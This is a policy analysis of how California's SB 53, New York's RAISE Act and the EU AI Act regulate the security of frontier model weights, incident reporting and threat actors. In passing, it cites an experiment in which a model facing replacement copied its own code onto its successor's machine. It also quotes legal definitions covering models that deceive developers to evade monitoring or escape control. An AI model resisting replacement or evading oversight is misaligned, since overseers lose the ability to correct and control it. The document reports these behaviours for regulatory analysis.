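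CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the later bill's legislative documents, quotes at length from Newsom's September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in the technology's national security implications, but his example was the threat AI might pose to the state's critical infrastructure. He didn't criticise the cybersecurity duty, so the requirement to protect weights seems to have failed because he opposed the bill for other reasons.

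Newsom then asked a group of experts for a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report favoured "trust but verify", with more openness from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessment. SB 53's sponsors wrote that the bill's requirement for cybersecurity policies directly mirrored a recommendation in that report.

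### What industry bargained away in 2025

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The July column below includes amendments that Wiener accepted in the Assembly's privacy committee that month.

| | SB 1047, passed August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning weights | Implement reasonable protections | Publish practices "in specific detail" | Publish the general approach and comply with it |
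| Attackers named | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
| When copying weights is an incident | When it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Always | When it results in death or injury |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeats | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

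The committee's staff wrote in September that the sponsors' side had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One concern was the weight clause, which the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups had singled out in July. They argued that publishing detailed security practices would help attackers, and compared it to a bank putting its camera locations and guards' routines online. By September the clause no longer included the words "in specific detail". The groups welcomed the change but still opposed the bill, partly because they thought developers shouldn't have to disclose cybersecurity information at all, even with redactions.

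This was a reasonable objection to publishing detailed descriptions of security measures, but a developer can give useful information without them. It could state which class of attacker it aims to stop and whether outside testers agree that it can. The EU's Code of Practice, published that same July, calls for signatories to state which class of attacker they aim to stop. The California amendments removed the demand for detail without replacing it.

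The coalition and the bill's supporters both assumed that weights need protecting, but they disagreed about what developers should have to publish. The dispute therefore doesn't show who either side thought might steal the weights.

The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to weights, with or without injury, which would have covered silent espionage. The September amendments narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This history suggests that the drafters cared about spying as well as violence, since their own version covered both and the injury condition was added as a concession to industry. The concession also shows that the bill's backers were willing to give up early notice of silent theft.

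One change instead strengthened the developer's obligations. The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its document, and the final Act added "comply with". "Implement" arguably already meant the same thing, but the added words make it harder for a company to claim that its framework was only a statement of intent.

Legislators had about a week to consider the final wording. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September and passed it by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously in May, but the Assembly added the publishing duties later, so that vote doesn't measure support for weight security.

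### The dangers supporters described

The Act opens with sixteen findings that formally state why the legislature acted. Most concern innovation, transparency and public trust. One lists the dangers as "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", wording taken almost directly from the working group's report. No finding mentions model weights, theft or a foreign state.

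The definition of catastrophic risk explains why weight security belongs in the framework at all. It covers the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster, and careless storage is how a thief gets a model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

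- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition doesn't cover a rival country's gain from a stolen model, and it doesn't count a fall in the developer's share price as damage. The exemption for information that the public can already find in much the same form outside AI models is also consistent with the fear of misuse.

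The definition covers less misuse than it seems to. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final version, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Trade groups had complained that ordinary software can also "assist" in a cyberattack. If a gang stole a model and directed it step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack would apparently fall outside the second category, although most people would regard it as a central example of catastrophic misuse.

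The committee's staff illustrated the same dangers with examples. They cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also cited researchers who changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. In discussing cyberattacks, they described state-sponsored attackers as people who might use AI against infrastructure. Their closest example to exfiltration was an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. They used it to illustrate loss of control.

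The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project's letter, written with a coalition of technology equity groups, relied on the working group's report throughout and repeated its list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It pointed out that developers had warned of serious risks and had already promised to manage them, but that no law required them to tell the public how. Wiener's statement used the same passage from the report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary prepared for the Senate's last vote, reprints both the letter and the statement and does not mention China, theft or espionage.

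Anthropic endorsed SB 53 between the July and September hearings. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a change that had removed the duty to protect weights. It also warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete, which is a version of the underinvestment premise applied to safety in general. Anthropic later accused Chinese companies of using its models' answers to copy them, but it didn't mention foreign copying of any kind in the letter.

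These documents give the reasons supporters stated, which may differ from the reason the bill became law. The best evidence of that reason is what changed after the veto of SB 1047. The same author sent the same Governor a bill that dropped most of the mandates, followed the advice of the Governor's own experts and required little of companies beyond what they already did. Supporters cited those features repeatedly. The argument that carried SB 53 was probably that it was modest and followed the experts' advice. Fear of catastrophe explains why anyone wanted a bill, but SB 1047 had rested on the same fear and failed. The weight clause most likely passed as part of a package, and nothing suggests that it gained or lost the bill a vote.

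### How China came up

The table gathers references to China, foreign states, theft and national security in the Act, the Assembly committee's July and September analyses, and the letters and veto message that CalMatters reproduces with them.

| Who raised it | What they mentioned | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | DeepSeek's R1 model | An example of a frontier model |
| Committee staff | State-sponsored actors | Showing who might use AI for cyberattacks |
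| The working group, then the business coalition | The Chinese company DeepSeek | Arguing that small companies can build risky models, so a law shouldn't depend on a developer's size |
| The business coalition | "Foreign adversaries" | Warning that they might steal developers' risk summaries from the state |
| Newsom, in the 2024 veto message | National security | Defending California's right to regulate AI |
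| The legislature, in the Act | Theft | Listing it among the crimes a model might commit unsupervised |
| The legislature, in the Act | National security | Allowing redactions, and urging officials to take care when they pass reports on |

Nobody in this list argues that China will steal model weights. The closest is the coalition's warning about foreign adversaries, which it used to argue for giving the state less information. The warning concerned the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. Oddly, opponents used DeepSeek to argue that the bill covered too few developers. This argument has some merit, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. But widening the law would have done little about DeepSeek itself, which California could hardly police.

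Outside these documents, opponents of state AI laws have used China differently, to argue that regulation would make America lose its lead. In their view, state rules take time and money from American developers but not from Chinese ones. They also argue that the American lead is small enough for this difference to matter, and that losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* made the first half of this case against SB 1047, warning that the bill would give an edge to Chinese companies free of "such onerous controls". Against SB 53, the trade association Chamber of Progress made a milder claim that didn't name China, writing that vague definitions could push AI development "out of state or abroad".

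SB 53's supporters mainly replied that the bill would impose little burden. Secure AI Project wrote that it required little of large companies compared with what they already did voluntarily, and nothing of small ones. Anthropic noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices while competing hard with each other. Wiener said the bill would show that safety "does not stifle success". This is a good argument for SB 53, where the main burden is writing documents and following them. It would have been weaker for SB 1047, which required yearly audits, the ability to shut a model down and reasonable care to prevent disasters.

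The claim that Chinese developers escape these costs is mostly right. SB 53's definitions don't depend on nationality, so a Chinese company above the thresholds would count as a large frontier developer under the law. But the Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property within reach of a California court.

The competition argument seems to support a duty to protect model weights. Someone who values a lead of a few months over China should be especially worried about a theft that could hand over a finished model, and this duty ought to be the last part of SB 1047 they would give up. The forum post avoids the contradiction by claiming that no defence will stop a determined attacker, so the duty costs money and protects nothing. But defences that fail against a state's top-priority operation may still stop its routine ones, and if each attack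 takes more people and time, the attacker can mount fewer of them.

### The case for and against setting no standard

The committee's staff said that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". Supporters considered this a strength. Security methods change quickly, and a standard fixed in a 2025 statute might soon have required the wrong defences. The working group hoped that if companies had to publish their safety measures and outsiders verified them, companies would compete to do better.

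The committee's staff had made the best case against relying on disclosure alone. In July they wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams, and that the public shouldn't expect large developers to assess themselves honestly without oversight. Wiener agreed to add yearly outside audits from 2030, which would have left time for an auditing industry to develop. By September the bill no longer included them. The audits would not have set a security standard anyway, because the auditor's job was to check whether a developer had followed its own document and whether the document was clear enough to check. A company with weak defences could have passed if it had described them clearly and kept to them.

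Disclosure probably works least well for weight security. Customers and journalists can check a model's behaviour against what the developer has published, but they can't inspect the developer's servers, and the Act lets the developer withhold the details they would need for a comparison. Customers also have little reason to punish weak security, since a secret theft of the weights doesn't affect the service they get. Pressure to improve security would have to come from investors, insurers, security researchers or the federal government, and the Act gives none of them the unredacted text of what developers publish.

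The disclosure requirement still reaches companies that would otherwise publish nothing, and the Legislature found that not all developers were reporting enough. It also makes retreats visible, because a developer that drops a security commitment must publicly explain why within a month. But these effects depend on how much developers commit to in the first place. The Act gives a company with good security a reason to maintain it, but allows a company with poor security to comply without improving. The Legislature comes close to conceding this in the last of its sixteen findings, which says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York's amended law uses the same wording for weights and also lets developers decide how much to commit to.

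## New York: the RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter on developers than California's law. It would have required them to guard against "sophisticated actors" and to report a theft of weights that raised the risk of mass harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's text, which dropped the stronger wording on weights. Neither side seems to have fought over that wording. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, argued for the bill mostly by citing the risks of biological weapons and crimes committed by AI.

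### The text the legislature passed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that passed. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written "safety and security protocol" and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for the models under the developer's control. Those protections, if successfully implemented, had to "appropriately reduce" the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

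Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The Attorney General could probably have challenged weak security itself under the bill, as under SB 1047. The definition of a safety and security protocol included a standard, so a document describing flimsy protections would arguably not have qualified, and a developer with nothing better would have broken the law. The bill separately ordered developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and those could include safeguards against theft. However, *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill", and the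 verb "describe" supports that view.

The courts had almost no time to settle the point, because the original text seems to have been in force for about a week. By its own terms, the Act took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later.

A reportable "safety incident" included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If an intelligence service stole the weights, kept them secret and only wanted to study the model, the developer might have argued that the theft had not made mass deaths more likely. A critic could reply that a copy outside the developer's control raises the risk whoever holds it, which would be hard to dispute if the developer had itself rated the model dangerous.

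### Who counts as a sophisticated actor

The Act never defined "sophisticated actors". In ordinary usage the phrase covers both foreign intelligence services and well-funded criminal gangs, and its likely origin supports that reading. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the bill as inspired by SB 1047, which would have required protection against "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The word "other" implies that advanced persistent threats, usually state-backed hackers, are one kind of sophisticated actor. New York's drafters left out the first half of the phrase, which made the clause vaguer but probably didn't narrow it. They also wrote "actors" rather than "person", which the Act defines in a way that leaves out governments. That may suggest they meant to include governments here, though they may only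 have copied the wording of SB 1047.

The clause covered Chinese state hackers, but only as people who might cause mass harm. If a Chinese laboratory stole a model to catch up with American developers, the loss would not count as critical harm, because it would involve no weapon and no crime by the model. Under the tests for the reason written into a rule, the clause was aimed at catastrophic misuse and accounted for strong attackers.

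An edit made during 2025 fits the same reading. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, let developers redact their protocols to protect "United States national security". The version that passed dropped this provision and did not mention national security at all. This is weak evidence, since developers could still withhold anything that federal law controlled, but legislators worried about Chinese spies would have had some reason to keep the phrase.

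The clause required "reasonable" protections but didn't set a specific level. Such protections need not stop every attack, and experts disagree about what would stop a state. A developer at RAND's SL3 could therefore have argued that it had done enough, even though the clause covered state-level attackers.

### What replaced it

The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one based on California's law.

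| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning weights | Implement a protocol describing reasonable protections | Publish practices for securing unreleased weights, and comply with them |
| Attackers named | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
| When theft of weights is an incident | When it shows an increased risk of critical harm | When it results in death or bodily injury |
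| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| State access to the full document | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No right in the Act, though the office may make rules on sending it documents |
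| Who has the heavier duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York uses California's clause on weights, but it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each item on the list, including weight security. California's trade groups had gotten a similar phrase removed from SB 53 by arguing that detail helps attackers.

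The public may not learn much from the extra detail, because New York also lets developers redact information to protect their cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a commentator who expects developers to redact their frameworks more heavily than the shorter transparency reports they must publish for each model.

The amended Act defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

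- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

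Only the item on deception applies before anyone has been harmed. A developer must therefore report a model that dangerously deceives it, but need not report the theft of that model if no one has yet been harmed. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to do so. California's definition has the same oddity.

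The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. For most incidents, this deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days. It makes little difference for stolen weights, because the 72 hours don't start until the developer determines or reasonably believes that the theft has caused injury.

### What the change cost

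Removing "sophisticated actors" probably weakened the act less than removing "reasonable". The state could use the word "reasonable" to judge whether developers had done enough. "Sophisticated actors" described the attackers developers had to consider. If the drafters had moved that phrase into a law that only requires publication, a developer could have satisfied it with one vague sentence.

The amendment also removed the state's early warning of theft and the Attorney General's right to see a nearly complete protocol. Together, these provisions could have let officials learn of a break-in and compare the developer's defences with what it had promised, but under the amended text they may never hear about the break-in.

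The amendment improved on the original in some ways. The old duty began only when a developer was about to deploy a model. Deployment included the company's own use but not training or testing, so a developer could have kept a finished model on its servers for months without a protocol. The new framework applies to a developer's frontier models whether or not it has deployed them, and a thief may want an unreleased model most. The weight clause now mentions insiders and covers sabotage. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and the threshold for mass harm has fallen from 100 casualties to just over 50.

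The amendment also removed distilled models from the law. The original counted a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause put duties on whoever trained the smaller model but did not protect the larger one from being copied. MultiState pointed out that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using distillation, but American developers also routinely distil their own flagship models into cheaper versions.

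### What the sponsors said they feared

In the memorandum accompanying the RAISE Act, Bores wrote that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". This wording fits both the catastrophic-misuse argument ("intentionally") and the loss-of-control argument ("unintentionally"). He wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and "disclose major security incidents". The passages MultiState quotes from the memorandum don't mention China.

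Gounardes's public statements were about physical harm. When the Senate passed the bill on 12 June, he compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). In July the two sponsors responded to a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". They said it was time to regulate AI "to prevent catastrophe" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). Another New York State Senate release cited the International AI Safety Report on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which SB 53's findings also list.

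The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' statement at signing, mentioned cybersecurity to prevent model theft, alongside bioweapons and automated crime. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), a repost of a CNBC article, used the example of a model "stolen by a malicious actor" to explain the 72-hour rule, without specifying what kind of actor.

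In the same article, Bores cited Anthropic's disclosure two weeks earlier that China had used the company's Claude model in a cyberattack. This is the clearest case of a sponsor invoking China in support of the bill. Bores was treating the Chinese state as a dangerous user of an American model, which is a form of the catastrophic-misuse argument rather than the Chinese-theft argument. The attackers had used Claude through Anthropic's own service, so they didn't need the weights.

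He made his fullest case for binding rules in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He compared the bill to New York's data-security law, under which the Attorney General has won settlements and lawsuits against companies that protect personal data badly. He wrote that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but that without enforcement they "race to the bottom". In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, he told the privacy association IAPP that AI companies' behaviour hadn't matched their past commitments and that the bill held them to "even less than what they promised".

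This argument also rests on the underinvestment premise. The comparison with data security is a good argument for a duty of *reasonable* protection, which was in the bill but is not in the amended law.

The sponsors didn't base their public case on Chinese theft, though a legislator may have raised it in the floor debate or in private.

### How the governor got California's text

After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can agree to sign it in exchange for changes, which the legislature then makes through a second bill called a chapter amendment. Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

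Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that talks seemed to stall because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators couldn't accept how much it weakened the bill. Hochul's proposal had given companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. In the final deal, legislators kept their 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief test but gave up the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

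In the memorandum she issued when she signed the bill on 19 December, Hochul wrote that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also described an agreed provision that would let a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Berman and Oberfield read this as an effort to soften companies' liability (*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). The provision would have suited a developer whose model had been stolen and altered by a thief, but the amended Act does not include it.

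The complaint about specificity could apply to the security clause, since the bill defined neither "reasonable" protections nor "sophisticated actors". If Hochul had that vagueness in mind, the amendment only partly addresses it, because the new clause is more precise about what developers must protect but less precise about how well they must protect it, or from whom.

Federal pressure may also have encouraged New York to match California's text. Shortly before Hochul signed, the White House issued an executive order to curb state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Matching California made New York's law look less like an addition to a patchwork of differing state laws. Hochul still defied Washington publicly, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from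 the harms of AI. I do."

Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment in January. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it that month and called it "a strong and sensible standard", as quoted in Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

### The campaign against Bores

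Five months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, and a month before Hochul signed it, a super PAC called Leading the Future made Bores its first target. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that sided with Bores, described Leading the Future as a $100 million fund financed by AI executives.

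The fund's leaders argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American developers and help China win the AI race. Opponents of California's bills had made the same argument, which doesn't depend on China stealing anything.

The campaign came too late to affect the legislature's vote. It may have added to the pressure on Hochul, but MultiState's account of the negotiations doesn't mention it, and she had other reasons to prefer a text that companies already had to follow in California. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, so the fund didn't represent the whole industry.

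### Whether anyone objected to securing weights

Opponents criticised almost every other part of the bill. A coalition letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, criticised the bill's "rigid pre-deployment framework" and its paperwork, and argued that developers would be held responsible for third-party misuse they couldn't foresee. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned of a de facto ban on releasing large open models in New York. Bores told CNBC that opponents had fiercely opposed the ban on deploying dangerous models.

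The objection about third parties is the most relevant to weight security, because a thief is a third party. As introduced, the bill held a developer responsible for harm by another person if the developer's activities had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". That could have included almost any use of a stolen model. The version that passed held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, "security measures" or safety protocols could have reasonably prevented the harm. The sponsors considerably narrowed developers' responsibility for harm done with stolen models, but developers could still be responsible for harm that reasonable security would have prevented.

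The clause on securing model weights barely changed. The phrase "including by sophisticated actors" appeared in the March 2025 text, in an intermediate version published by the New York State Senate, and in the bill that passed. The list of weight-related incidents also stayed the same. During those months, the sponsors dropped yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections, and replaced penalties based on training costs with fixed sums. If anyone had strongly opposed the weight clause, its wording would probably have changed too.

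The amendment changed that wording, but Hochul had asked for California's text as a whole. Legislators used their bargaining power on deadlines and oversight. They either accepted the injury condition to get a deal or didn't see how much it weakened the theft rule. So there is little reason to think that views about weight security, or about who might steal weights, decided the outcome.

### What the new office could restore

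The office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add to the law, and California has no regulator with that power. Large developers must fund the office, file a disclosure statement with it and renew the statement every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The list might reveal a foreign investor, though the Act doesn't require developers to report owners' nationality.

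The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include requiring developers to send the office their frameworks, which could restore some of the access the Attorney General lost. The office might also try to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody. A developer would object that the legislature deliberately included injury in the definition and that an agency can't remove it. The office could answer that it was adding a new kind of report, not changing the definition. The power is worded broadly enough to make that answer plausible, but a court might not accept it.

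The office would find it harder to demand stronger security, because this power concerns what developers report and publish. Requiring it would probably take another statute. In May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendment, Gounardes introduced a bill that would set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

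## The European Union: what the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

The EU AI Act goes further than the laws of California and New York, because it requires developers to protect their most capable models adequately and lets a regulator fine them if they don't. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. A developer that signs the Code must decide which attackers it will defend against, including at least well-organised criminals and insiders. It must also report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

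### The binding duty

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 55*, the duty began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters gave as examples of the models they had in mind.

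According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the purpose of the duty, protection against risks from "malicious use or attacks" should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and "unauthorised access or model theft". It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals explain a European law and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties themselves.

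The recital fits the catastrophic-misuse argument better than the Chinese-theft argument, although its mention of algorithms could suggest a concern with trade secrets, and so with Chinese theft. It is about systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. An American company's loss of its lead over a Chinese rival doesn't obviously qualify, but a stolen algorithm would matter under this definition if it helped someone build a dangerous model.

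The Act may not cover some of the models most worth stealing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The recital calls for protection throughout a model's life, but only "if appropriate". A company could therefore argue that a model it uses only for its own research falls outside the Act. Signatories of the Code would find this harder to argue, because they accept that their duties begin during development.

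EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this duty. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. It took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, new powers to inspect business premises. But those powers concern AI systems, meaning the products built on models, and cover only premises inside the EU, so an inspector couldn't use them to enter an American data centre and see how a developer guards its weights.

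The number of models covered may still change, because the European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 computing operations is under review. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. Raising the threshold would remove the security duty from those weaker models, which a thief has less reason to steal.

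### How a voluntary code shows compliance

Under Article 55(2), a company may rely on an approved code to show that it complies with the Act, until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as adequate.

Signing the Code makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, so the Code is a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. The Office may also send these companies more requests for information and for access to their models.

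The Commission also recognised that signatories might need time to implement the Code fully, citing the cybersecurity measures as an example. A company acting in good faith would not necessarily break its commitments by starting late. Signatories can withdraw at any time, though they would then need to prove their compliance some other way.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the security chapter requires nothing of them in practice.

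Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which covers weight security. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta declined to sign the Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The list of signatories also omits the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies must still meet Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. For a company that publishes its weights, the Code's security commitment would end on the day of release anyway.

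### Choosing the attackers

The chapter's rules on weights are in Commitment 6. Its purpose is to keep the systemic risks that could arise from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
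- large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

This list matches the catastrophic-misuse and loss-of-control arguments. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the chapter's examples include "economic security" and "concentration of power". A company could cite these examples to treat theft by a foreign government as a systemic risk in itself, but the chapter doesn't require this.

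Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a Security Goal specifying the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The drafters settled on this wording after several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts.

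The Code's glossary defines a non-state external threat as an operation by roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's description of the outside attackers at SL3, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. The Code therefore sets a minimum standard, which neither American state law does.

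Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models. The definition also covers accidental leaks. It doesn't limit who directs an insider or what resources the insider has, so an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service would seem to count.

The phrase "other expected threat actors" doesn't settle whether a company must defend against states. A leading American developer would struggle to tell a regulator that it doesn't expect any foreign intelligence service to try to steal its models. But the company writes its own security goal, and the Code doesn't specify how strong a state operation the company must withstand. A company could include routine state operations and leave out the top-priority ones that RAND thought nobody could yet stop. Under the tests for inferring a rule's reason from its text, the minimum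 standard suggests a concern about criminals and rogue employees. The open category is consistent with a fear of Chinese theft but doesn't prove it.

### Meeting the goal

Measure 6.2 requires the company to put in place the security it needs to meet its goal, so a company that includes state-level attackers in its goal has also promised to stop them. As in California, a cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a modest goal, but the goal can't fall below the Code's minimum.

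Appendix 4 of the chapter lists the measures to use, each paired with an objective such as preventing unauthorised copying. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. This flexibility partly answers the worry that written security standards go out of date, because the objectives should outlast the techniques. The AI Office must then judge whether an unfamiliar defence works as well as the listed one.

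A company may also introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable, so a small experimental model does not need the same security as its best one. But a company might not know how capable a model is until it has tested it, and a partly trained model could be valuable to a thief with enough computing power to finish the training. The requirement to consider *expected* capabilities should push companies to tighten security before a model becomes dangerous.

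### Which models are exempt, and when the duty ends

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption reflects the open-model objection that guarding a closed model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already free. The comparison is with what the public can download, not with what Chinese developers have. The exemption is probably the clearest evidence in the chapter's provisions on weights that its text is about misuse.

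The chapter doesn't say whether its exemption for "inferior" models covers those that are worse overall or only those that are worse at everything. The difference matters for a model that is worse than an open rival at most tasks but much better at finding software flaws. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which suggests that a model with one unusually dangerous ability should stay protected. A closed model that equals the best open one is not inferior, so it remains covered.

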